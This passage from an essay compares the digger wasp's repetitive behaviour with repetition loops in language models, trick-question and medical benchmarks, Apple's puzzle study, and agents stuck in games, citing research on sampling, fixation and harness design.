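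Anyone can use the distinction between competence and performance to excuse any failure, so a defender of the wasp should name the obstacle and show that she does better without it. More time removed the obstacle for the adults with the keys. Removing an obstacle did not help the chimpanzee Nim much. Chimpanzees cannot make the sounds of English, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, and Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Nobody has identified an obstacle that keeps a digger wasp from acting on an understanding of her visits. She may have such an understanding, but the distinction alone is no reason to believe it.

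Philosophers have applied the distinction to AI as well. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers often use it to question a model's successes but seldom its failures. In one of their examples, Hu and Frank asked models to choose the better English sentence from pairs such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". They also measured which sentence each model treated as more probable, without asking it to choose. The models often did better on the second measure. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, and a model can fail at it while still being sensitive to the grammar itself.

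People can also respond by rote to things they understand. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues use this example to warn against inferring too much from similar mistakes by language models. Still, most people see the error as soon as somebody points it out. A failure that persists through forty chances to notice it is much stronger evidence of a lack of understanding than a single slip, although nobody can point out the wasp's error to her.

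### Three wasp programs

Suppose three programs each control a robot wasp in the cricket test. All of them fetch the cricket whenever it has moved, but they differ in what they do next:

- The *memoryless program* always goes below. It pulls the cricket in only if the cricket is still at the entrance when it comes up.
- The *counter* does the same, but it also counts how often the cricket has moved. When the count reaches five, it drags the cricket straight in.
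- The *planner* represents the goal, which is to get a cricket safely into the cell. It estimates the time and risk that each action involves and chooses the one with the lowest expected cost.

The memoryless program repeats the visit for as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket. The program with a counter breaks the routine at a count of five, so by that measure it passes the test. But the limit of five is arbitrary, and the program contains no more information about nests or crickets than the memoryless one.

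Carruthers makes a similar point about real insects. Some male crickets sing for mates, while others wait silently near a singer and try to intercept the females he attracts. A silent male may start to sing if a singer disappears. This behaviour is flexible, but Carruthers thinks an innate conditional rule could produce it without any beliefs or desires.

What the planner does depends on the costs. Suppose that a check takes ten seconds and that losing the cricket means another two hours of hunting, or 7,200 seconds. These numbers are invented. The check is worth making if it lowers the risk of losing the cricket by more than

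10 ÷ 7,200 ≈ 0.0014, or about 0.14 percent.

If skipping the check would mean losing one extra cricket in every 500, the planner goes down into the burrow. If an experimenter then moves the cricket and the estimates stay the same, it goes down again, and it can repeat this forty times. Its behaviour looks exactly like that of the memoryless program, although only the planner represents the goal.

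This calculation applies only to a risk that another check would reduce. A check is more likely to do that if the visit puts the wasp in position than if she is looking for intruders.

The planner would also behave differently if it learned from the disappearances. Suppose it comes to expect that the cricket will move nine times out of ten, and that each fetch takes 30 seconds. Insisting on a check would then take an average of 370 seconds, made up of nine failed rounds of 40 seconds each and a final check of ten seconds. That is worthwhile only if skipping the check raises the risk of losing the cricket by more than about 5 percentage points (370 ÷ 7,200). So forty repetitions are some evidence against a planner that learns, unless skipping the check is quite dangerous. They are much weaker evidence against a planner that represents what the visit is for but treats every disappearance as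 a separate accident. Such a planner would have a real limitation, because it would fail to recognise a persistent experimenter, but it would still grasp the purpose of the visit.

An experimenter could distinguish the programs by changing how useful the visit is. The table rests on the assumption that the wasp enters the burrow only to look for intruders.

| Situation | Memoryless program | Counter | Planner |
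|---|---|---|---|
| The cricket moves every time | Repeats the visit indefinitely | Drags the cricket in after five moves | Repeats the visit while the risk justifies it |
| A glass roof makes the whole nest visible from the entrance | Still goes below | Still goes below until the count reaches five | Skips the visit if the nest looks empty |
| Intruders become more common | No change | No change | Accepts more repetitions |

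Only the planner responds to the value of the visit, much as the mice with limited training responded to the value of the drink. But a programmer who had seen the table could add two more rules to the counter and get the same results as the planner.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test therefore needs many different probes, including some that neither programming nor natural selection is likely to have prepared the subject for. Moving a cricket forty times measures one response thoroughly, but it is only one kind of probe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that a single success or failure does not settle whether an AI system has a capacity. Varied probes also help to explain a failure. If a wasp copes with every change except those that require her to remember her last visit, the problem is more likely to be her memory than her grasp of the goal.

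The experimenter also has to know the purpose of the behaviour and decide in advance what would count as understanding it. Grzankowski and colleagues describe how much can depend on such a decision. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence goes against their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a system that never feels it has no beliefs, however well it uses information. Similarly, saying that the wasp does not understand her visits could mean that she cannot tell whether the nest is safe, or that she has no idea that a larva will need food. The cricket test has very little to do with the second meaning.

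A comparison group is necessary because people easily overestimate how well a creature with understanding would do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Luchins's water jar experiment helps correct that idea, since most of the people who had practised the long formula failed a simple problem that nearly everyone else solved.

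The groups also need comparable conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. For wasps, it would be useful to compare those that have already stored many crickets with others of the same species storing their first. If the experienced wasps are more persistent, practice may have made the routine more rigid.

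Finally, behaviour alone may be consistent with several explanations, so a fair test needs evidence about the internal mechanism. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a model called BERT, which had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of its shortcuts was to accept any conclusion that used only words from the first sentence. This often gives the right answer, but it would also lead BERT to accept that "the lawyer saw the doctor" follows from "the doctor saw the lawyer".

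Looking inside a system can also reveal hidden competence. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. The network had already formed a general method while memorised answers were still causing errors on new problems. An observer who saw only those errors would have concluded that the network had only memorised answers.

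A system may contain information that it does not use. For example, activity in a wasp's brain might reflect how many times she has recently entered her burrow. To show that she uses this information, a researcher would have to alter the activity and see whether she breaks the routine sooner or later than before.

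## Repetition loops in language models

Like the digger wasp, a language model can get stuck. In a repetition loop, it produces the same or nearly the same text again and again, sometimes until it reaches its length limit. Researchers can measure how likely the model is to repeat itself at each step, change one setting and run the same test again. The equivalent would be hard to do with a wasp, because it would mean altering the wasp's brain activity in the middle of a cricket test.

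### One token at a time

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model takes in the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A program called the sampler turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. That token is added to the text, and the model repeats the process with the longer text.

The formula for the probabilities is called the softmax. If token *i* has the score *s*ᵢ, its probability is

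*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *T* is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user chooses. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores. At a temperature of zero the sampler simply takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

Suppose only two tokens have a real chance, one that repeats the last word and one that moves on, and the repeating token's logit is higher by 2. At temperature *T*, its probability is then 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2/*T*)).

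| Temperature | Probability of repeating | Chance of fifty repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 40% |
| 0.2 | Above 0.9999 | 99.8% |

The model gives the same scores in all three rows. Someone who saw only the output would think the model was stuck at 0.2 and flexible at 1.

Like the earlier estimate for Brockmann's wasps, the table assumes that the chance of breaking out is the same at every repetition. In a language model, that chance usually falls, because each repetition becomes part of the model's next input.

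### How repetition feeds itself

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed that the sampler affects how often a model repeats itself. They had OpenAI's model GPT-2 continue 5,000 passages for up to 200 tokens each, and called a text repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, 74 percent of the texts were repetitive, compared with 0.28 percent of texts by people. When the sampler drew tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, 0.22 percent were repetitive, but much of the text was incoherent.

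"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" introduced a compromise that is now widely used, called nucleus or top-*p* sampling. The sampler keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 0.95, and discards the rest. This kept repetition to 0.36 percent and made the text more coherent.

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition makes further repetition more likely. They gave a model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded how likely it was to produce each token of the next copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 percent of the tokens. For example, "oranges" is more likely after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. Further copies raised the probability more, until it levelled off. Repeating strings of random words had a similar but weaker effect.

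Repeating itself is arguably reasonable for a model trained to predict text. If a document contains the same sentence twenty times in a row, the next sentence will probably be the same again. The problem is that the model produced the twenty copies itself. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between looping and repetition in the training data. They greatly reduced looping by making models ignore some of the repeated words during training. Xu and colleagues also had some success training their model on artificial repetitions, teaching it to make each further copy less likely.

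The effect also occurs in speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment on two models that can listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the models' recent output. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models repeated it over the next 20 seconds.

### Why reasoning models loop

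Loops became less common as models grew and their training data improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine such models problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some string of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. All nine models looped at low temperatures, and raising the temperature reduced looping. With greedy decoding, the smallest model in one family looped in 76 percent of its responses and the largest in 37 percent.

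Imperfect learning may be one cause of looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on reasoning written by the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30 percent of its responses, while its teacher looped in only 4 percent. A perfect copy would loop no more than its teacher, so the student must have learned something imperfectly. The student also looped more on hard problems (51 percent) than on easy ones (13 percent).

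To see how imperfect learning could cause loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small models on an artificial task. The model has to walk from a starting point to a junction and then along one of five paths to a goal. In the training examples, the walker takes the right step 70 percent of the time and goes back to the start 30 percent of the time. Suppose the model can't tell which path is right. It then has to divide the 70 percent among all five:

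0.7 ÷ 5 = 0.14, which is less than 0.3

Going back is now the most likely single move, so greedy decoding picks it every time, even though the training examples mostly went forward. The trained model got stuck this way and reached the goal in only 5.5 percent of tests, while picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20 percent.

Loops also appeared in a version with nothing hard to learn. The walker in the training examples picked paths at random until it found the goal, so an ideal model would give all five paths the same probability. The trained model gave some paths slightly higher probabilities, and these tended to be the same paths each time it came back to the junction. Greedy decoding turned these small differences into a loop, and the model succeeded in 44 percent of tests.

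Real models show similar patterns. On one contest problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to form a two-letter word and never moved on. On another, it repeatedly made the same mistake in a test for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction and started again.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared more models on 700 problems, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes, that they designed to provoke loops. They distinguished loops of digits from loops of statements. The table gives some of their results as percentages of responses.

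| Model | Digits | Statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1 | 44.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4 | 4.3 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9 | 2.9 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning | 4.4 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

These rates are weak evidence of how often models loop in everyday use. Neither Gemini nor Claude looped on any of the 2025 problems from the mathematics contest that Pipis and colleagues used. The sampler settings also differed between models, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

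In loops of repeated statements, the reasoning usually began to repeat before the wording did. The model's internal activity kept returning to the same few states while its sentences still differed.

### Getting out

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows how to calculate the exact chance that a language model breaks out of a loop. For wasps, an observer can only estimate this chance from how many break out. The chance that a model's loop survives is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, as in the temperature example, but with each probability updated as the repetitions accumulate.

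Chen and Wang found that top-*p* sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced partly to prevent loops, can make a loop inescapable. At a temperature of 0.5 in the earlier example, the repeating token has a probability of 0.98. With a threshold of 0.9, the sampler keeps that token and discards the other one, so the chance of fifty repeats rises from 40 percent to 100. Chen and Wang tested eleven fairly small models on text that they repeated up to 200 times. With this threshold, the sampler could only continue the loop during the last ten repetitions for between 71 and 100 percent of the test phrases, depending on the model. When the sampler discarded nothing, there was always some chance of leaving the loop.

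But that chance can be too small to matter. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for 360 pieces of structured text, such as tables and lists. With the usual settings, 59 looped until they reached the length limit. When the sampler kept every token and the temperature stayed the same, 53 still did.

Chen and Wang also tried a penalty that counts how often the same continuation has occurred and triples with each recurrence. When they added it to an existing penalty, the number of loops that ran to the limit fell from 150 to zero, out of 1,800 outputs from five models. The new penalty works much like the counter in the imaginary robot wasp, but it also interrupts useful repetition, as an overeager self-watcher would. When users asked for text to be repeated word for word several times, the success rate fell from above 90 percent to about 10 percent, although the older penalty alone did about as badly.

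### Two models in conversation

Two models can also fall into a loop when they talk to each other. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 answer each other for 25 turns. Each model received only the other's latest message, not the whole conversation. The researchers ran 50 conversations with different opening sentences, and 35 fell into repetition. One that began with train stations at night ended with a list of local shops that the writer liked to go to.

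Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on controversial topics. They converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared how the debates ended. The debates started out alike, but each model's debates then moved towards a style specific to that model, whatever the topic. This repetition is much looser than a loop, since the copies could still be writing new sentences.

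Ko and Geiping also summarise a result from the AI company Anthropic. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90 percent of their conversations went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, ending with a very small vocabulary. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplifies the other's tendencies, but nobody has established this.

Some conversations between language models end in exact repetition. In an informal experiment, two copies of GPT-5.2 began by discussing climbing and ended up sending each other the same short sentences about how gyms grade their routes. The set-up may partly explain this. People can leave when they run out of things to say, but the experimenter's program keeps prompting the models for another message, so repeating the last one may be as good a response as any.

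### The model and the wasp

In the cricket test, the experimenter causes the repetition. If he stops moving the cricket, the wasp pulls it in and the loop ends. A language model writing alone causes its own loop, and each round makes the next more likely. The wasps show no sign of this effect. The Peckhams' wasp became more willing, or at least no less willing, to skip the visit as the trials went on. Two models in conversation fall between these cases, because they produce the repetition themselves but a program makes them continue.

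It is unclear whether a wasp has any record of her last visit. A language model usually has one, because its earlier output is part of the text it takes in. Metacat used its record of failures to avoid repeating them, but in an ordinary language model, repetition in the earlier text makes further repetition more likely.

Researchers can also detect loops from a model's internal activity. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, trained a simple classifier that recognised repetitive passages with an accuracy of about 90 percent or more in most of their tests on one model. Their conclusion that models are "self-aware" when trapped in a loop goes too far, because the classifier can detect a loop from the model's activity even if the model itself cannot. Duan and colleagues built a similar detector that caught between 64 and 76 percent of statement loops before the wording began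 to repeat, but also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of normal responses.

A wasp's loop ends when she skips the visit, gives up or outlasts the experimenter, as Fabre's wasp did. A model may leave a loop because the sampler picks a different token, much as Copycat found new answers by chance. Otherwise the loop continues until the model reaches its length limit or somebody intervenes. Xie and colleagues write that models are unlikely to leave a loop on their own, but in their results this depends on the temperature. With greedy decoding, at least 82 percent of the passages after the start of a loop were repetitive in the two models they measured. At a temperature of 0.6, the share ranged from 14 to 97 percent, so in some tests the models often left the loop.

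### When a model remarks on its loop

Some models comment on being stuck. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case in which the model kept writing 81.0 milliwatts although its reasoning pointed to 405 or 810. It wrote "I keep writing the wrong number!" and carried on. This kind of behaviour appeared in about 0.01 percent of transcripts, and the model usually recovered. Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, also has a section on it.

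By Hofstadter's standard, a model that remarks on its loop is less sphexish than one that says nothing, as long as the repetition prompted the remark. But people often complain in writing about being stuck, so the model might produce the remark only because it fits the style of the text. Researchers could test this by replacing the repetition with other text of the same length and seeing whether the remark still appears. They could also delete the remark and see whether the model then takes longer to leave the loop. If deleting it makes no difference, the model can detect the loop but can't use what it detects. Von Bülow's definition doesn't require a failure to notice, so it would not distinguish between a model that remarks on its loop and one that says nothing.

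A model's remark that it is repeating itself can also become part of the loop. Duan and colleagues found that loops of statements often follow attempts at self-correction, and that words such as "But" and "Wait" are unusually common just before the repetition starts. The first such remark is some evidence that the model has detected the loop, but if it writes the same sentence twenty times, the later copies are just more repetition.

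### Faults in sampling and failures to understand

Researchers can test whether the sampler is causing a loop by changing the sampler and keeping the model the same. When Holtzman and colleagues did this with GPT-2, nearly all the repetition disappeared, so the model's loops under greedy decoding were poor evidence of what it had or hadn't learned.

In the artificial walks, the effect of raising the temperature depended on what the model had already learned. When the paths in the training examples were random, a higher temperature increased the model's success rate from 44 percent to about 99, because the model had learned what it needed and greedy decoding was hiding this. When there was one right path to learn, a higher temperature shortened the loops, but the model did no better than chance because it had not learned which path to take.

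Xie and colleagues ran a similar test on real models. When their classifier detected a loop, they cut the text off there and added a prompt to finish the answer. With greedy decoding, this shortened the outputs by 25 to 57 percent but changed accuracy by no more than about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Accuracy should have clearly improved if the loops had been preventing many correct answers, so many of the loops probably occurred on problems that the models could not solve anyway. This is not conclusive, because the unsuccessful reasoning was still in the model's context and there was only limited room to continue, so a fresh start might have helped more.

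Even when a loop begins with something the model hasn't learned, the gap in its knowledge may be small. In the divisibility problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B worked out that a number divisible by 22 must be divisible by 2 and by 11, but then got the rule for 11 wrong. A student might make the same mistake, but most students would not keep repeating it.

How long a loop lasts is even weaker evidence, because it depends heavily on the temperature, on which tokens the sampler discards and on how much each repetition raises the probability of another. Xu and colleagues found this effect even in strings of random words, which have no meaning to understand.

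## AI systems on changed problems and long tasks

People who doubt that language models understand anything usually point to an answer that seems too foolish for anyone who had understood the question, or to a familiar method that a model applies where it doesn't fit. They seldom mention loops, and few use the word "sphexish", but they are making the rigidity argument, because they assume that a system that understood would have noticed the mistake.

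### Nonsense questions for GPT-3

In 2020 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had just released. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* they granted that its prose was fluent but concluded from a series of failures that its understanding of the world was often badly wrong. In one of their stories, somebody adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with the drinker's death.

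Two years later, in an essay for *The Economist* titled *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, Hofstadter described questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to the same model. GPT-3 answered that the record for walking across the English Channel was 18 hours and 33 minutes. It also gave a date for the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt, and said that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about. He had made much the same complaint about the wasp, that it doesn't notice what it is doing.

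The test was not entirely fair, because GPT-3 had no warning that a question might be nonsense, and people rarely ask such questions in earnest. If one question in a thousand is nonsense, becoming 80 percent sure that a particular question is nonsense takes evidence about 4,000 times as likely to appear in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. If a warning leads a reader to expect that half the questions are nonsense, evidence only four times as likely to appear in a nonsense question is enough.

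Other users told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" whenever a question made no sense, and it then rejected many absurd questions. Ernest Davis got mixed results with a similar prompt. GPT-3 responded correctly when he asked for the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster, but it answered "I don't know" when he asked whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco and whether Homer quoted the Sermon on the Mount. With a warning, GPT-3 could detect some nonsense that it had otherwise not pointed out, but it did not reliably recognize what was impossible.

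People also answer absurd questions. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble asked 97 primary-school pupils the age of the captain of a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats. Seventy-six of them calculated an age. They presumably knew that sheep have no bearing on a captain's age, but they were used to school problems that have an answer. An adult asked about fried eggs in casual conversation would probably do better than GPT-3, though Hofstadter and Bender did not report trying their questions on people.

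Users found that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later in 2022, rejected Hofstadter's questions without being specially warned about them. In 2023 Hofstadter told the interviewer Amy Jo Kim that the progress of these systems had shaken some of his core beliefs. He now expected AI to overtake people, and the prospect frightened and depressed him. He had never thought deep thinking could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction, and he said he had been naive. Still, he complained in *The Atlantic* that summer that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice sounded nothing like him.

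In 2022 Hofstadter had already allowed that a future network might form flexible concepts and recognise absurd questions, but he said that consciousness would also require it to know its own habits, strengths and weaknesses. He thought that stage was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to it. He later changed his position much more because of the general speed of progress than because of a better version of his test. A model that rejects a question about fried eggs could still lack the self-knowledge he had required.

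Programmers meet a more practical form of the problem in what Andrew Stellman, who writes about programming for the publisher O'Reilly, calls the "rehash loop". An AI tool answers each complaint about its code with the same broken solution under new variable names. Stellman attributes this partly to a lack of real understanding, but he recommends supplying a missing fact, such as a constraint the programmer forgot to mention, and writes that a small addition is usually enough. If he is right, the tool lacked information in many of these loops. Even a tool that understood the code perfectly might fail without that information, though ideally it would ask for it.

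### Familiar problems with a twist

A changed-problem test works like the critical problem in Luchins's water jar experiment. It looks like a problem the solver has often seen, but the usual answer is wrong.

One well-known example alters an old riddle. In the original, a boy and his father have a car accident, the father dies, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is her son. The riddle depends on readers assuming that the surgeon is a man. The altered version explicitly identifies the surgeon as the boy's father, then ends with the question of who the surgeon is. Several leading models of 2024 often answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

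In the same year, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, since the smaller kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points among the models tested, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The results suggest that the models were matching words such as "but five of them" to a subtraction common in their training data. It would help to know how many schoolchildren would make the same mistake, since they also learn to expect that every number in a problem matters.

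SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday physical and social situations, many of them trick questions. Nine people with no special training averaged 83.7 percent. When the test came out in 2024, the best of 13 models, o1-preview, scored 41.7 percent. GPT-4o scored 17.8 percent, barely better than guessing among the six options. A prompt tailored to the test improved the scores only slightly, so a missing hint doesn't explain most of the early failures.

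Scores have risen since then. Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4 percent in late 2025. In September 2026, according to the website Tabbit, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5, both above the human average. Their lead is small, and the human average is based on only 225 answers, 25 from each of nine participants. Chance alone gives it a margin of error of about five points either way, so the best models are roughly level with untrained people on this test. The 2024 scores did not show a lasting inability of language models to handle trick questions.

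### Medical habits

Luchins studied what psychologists call the *Einstellung* effect, and two research teams have looked for it in medicine. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions that each invite a habitual answer. In one, the patient takes a blood-thinning drug, which suggests a bleed in the brain, but the patient has no brain. In another, somebody has measured a patient's blood pressure on an amputated limb. The model o1 recommended measuring it again on the forehead with a type of cuff that does not exist.

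Five doctors averaged 66 percent. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52 percent, and most scored below 50. All the models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the five doctors gave the wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 got about half right, both on those 20 and on the other 80. If the same habits had misled the doctors and the model, the model should have done worse on the 20. They seem to have failed for different reasons, though 20 questions are too few to be sure.

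Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a better design in *MedEinst*, because they tested each model on two versions of the same case. They made 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair is the control. In the second, the trap, they changed only the few details that distinguish the disease from its closest rival, so that the rival became the right diagnosis. A model falls into the trap if it diagnoses the control correctly and then gives the same diagnosis for the second case.

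The published rates make it possible to work out what happened in every 100 pairs.

| Model | Control right | Both right | Control right, fell into the trap | Control right, another wrong answer to the trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 16 | 28 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B with ECR-Agent | 69 | 24 | 23 | 22 |

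GPT-5 fell into the trap in 52 percent of the pairs in which it had solved the control. Guessing alone could explain this rate, so it is weak evidence of fixation. The controls were hard too, because Chen and colleagues had deliberately chosen cases in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable. A model that could not tell the two diseases apart and picked one at random each time would solve about half the controls, then fall into the trap in about half of those pairs.

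There is still some sign of fixation, since both models stayed with the old disease more than the half of the time expected from random choice. In traps where GPT-5 had solved the control and chose one of the two diseases, it stayed with the old one 28 times for every 16 times it switched. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed 33 times for every 11 times it switched.

Chen and colleagues also argue that stronger models are more prone to the effect, because they have absorbed the usual patterns more thoroughly. The data don't really support this. A small medical model, Lingshu-7B, had a low trap rate of 37 percent, but it got both cases right in only 3 percent of pairs. It avoided many traps by giving a different wrong answer.

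The last row of the table gives the results after Chen and colleagues added ECR-Agent, a procedure that makes the model list the evidence for and against each diagnosis. They also let the model look up medical knowledge and learn from earlier cases. It then solved both cases in a pair twice as often, mostly because it diagnosed more controls correctly. Among the pairs in which it solved the control, the share in which it also solved the trap rose only from 29 to 35 percent.

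Four doctors checked a sample of 1,500 pairs and found 96 percent of them sound, but the comparison doesn't include doctors' scores. Doctors would probably do better than the models on the traps, but the results for Kim's questions are a reason not to assume they would do very well.

*From Small to Large* (November 2026) reports how twelve current models did on four medical tests, first with the usual answer choices and then without them, while the medical content stayed the same. The models scored at or above expert level with the choices but did much worse without them. Two models specialised for medicine, both called MedGemma, lost about 40 points each.

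Memorisation of the questions explains little of the models' high scores. The researchers showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to reconstruct the question. The models could not do this for 73 to 91 percent of the questions, yet their accuracy on those questions was close to their overall accuracy. They seem to have used the choices to narrow down the answer. People do that too, so the drop would be more informative if doctors had also taken both versions.

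### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four kinds of puzzle, making each steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Many readers took the paper as proof that reasoning models do not reason.

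A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of a perfect solution is then

- 0.99^31 ≈ 73 percent with five disks,
- 0.99^127 ≈ 28 percent with seven disks,
- 0.99^1023 ≈ 0.003 percent with ten disks.

A small, constant error rate is therefore enough to cause a collapse. The Apple team did not test people, but most people who know the method would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves if they had to write them down without touching any disks.

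A widely read reply by Alex Lawsen, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, identified two further problems. The longest solutions exceeded the models' output limit, and some models wrote that they were stopping for that reason. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles that the models failed had no solution. When Lawsen asked models for a short program to print the moves for a large Tower of Hanoi, they wrote it correctly.

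The reply does not explain all of the models' failures. The program for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so a model could reproduce it from memory. A Spanish team later repeated two of the puzzles. With the impossible cases removed, the model they tested easily solved very large river crossings but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, which takes only 255 moves. So some of the original failures were real, but in those cases the models failed to carry out a long procedure accurately, which is different from not knowing what the procedure is for.

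### Agents that get stuck

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, using software called a harness that returns the result of each action to the model. Agents are more like the wasp than a model that answers a single question is, because an agent can repeat an action even after receiving a result that shows the action failed.

In February 2025 Anthropic began a public livestream of Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*, a video game from the 1990s. The model often misread the screen and walked into walls. It spent more than three days in a cave called Mt. Moon before it found the exit. Its context could hold only a limited amount of play, so it relied on its own notes. When a note was wrong, the model could go back to places it had already searched.

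Google's report on Gemini 2.5 describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing *Pokémon Blue*, spent many hours looking for an item called Tea. Players need Tea in a later remake, but it does not exist in the original game. Unlike the wasp, Gemini had a record of what it was doing, but that record kept it stuck. According to the report, once a false statement gets into an agent's summary of its goals, the agent keeps reading it and can pursue an impossible goal for a long time.

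Gemini finished the game in May 2025 after about 800 hours. After the developer improved the harness, a second run took about 400 hours. A child usually needs fewer than 40. That August, GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* in about 6,500 steps, compared with about 18,000 for the older model o3. Runs by different companies' models are hard to compare because some harnesses gave the model a map and others only a picture of the screen.

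A better-controlled example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. The player has to discover each game's rules and aim by trying things, so a fixed routine is little use. The programmer Simon Willison reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that OpenAI had adapted. The adapted harness kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next, so the model could build on what it had already worked out. It also cost less to run.

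The model was the same in both cases. Its main handicap in the first was losing its earlier reasoning, so that score alone could wrongly suggest that it could not grasp more than a third of the games. People keep their memories between moves, so the second harness arguably gives a fairer comparison. According to OpenAI, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels.

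Other current models do far worse. In the table kept by ARC Prize, which runs the test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5 and 72.9 percent on the two earlier versions of ARC-AGI but 3.3 percent on the third. The earlier versions are puzzles with coloured grids, and solving them evidently does not guarantee that a model can explore an unfamiliar game. Astra's two scores suggest that some of that gap may be due to the harness.

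### Holding on to an assumption

Anthropic has documented agents that were almost the reverse of the wasp. They kept finding new ways to reach their goal but held on to a false assumption about where they were.

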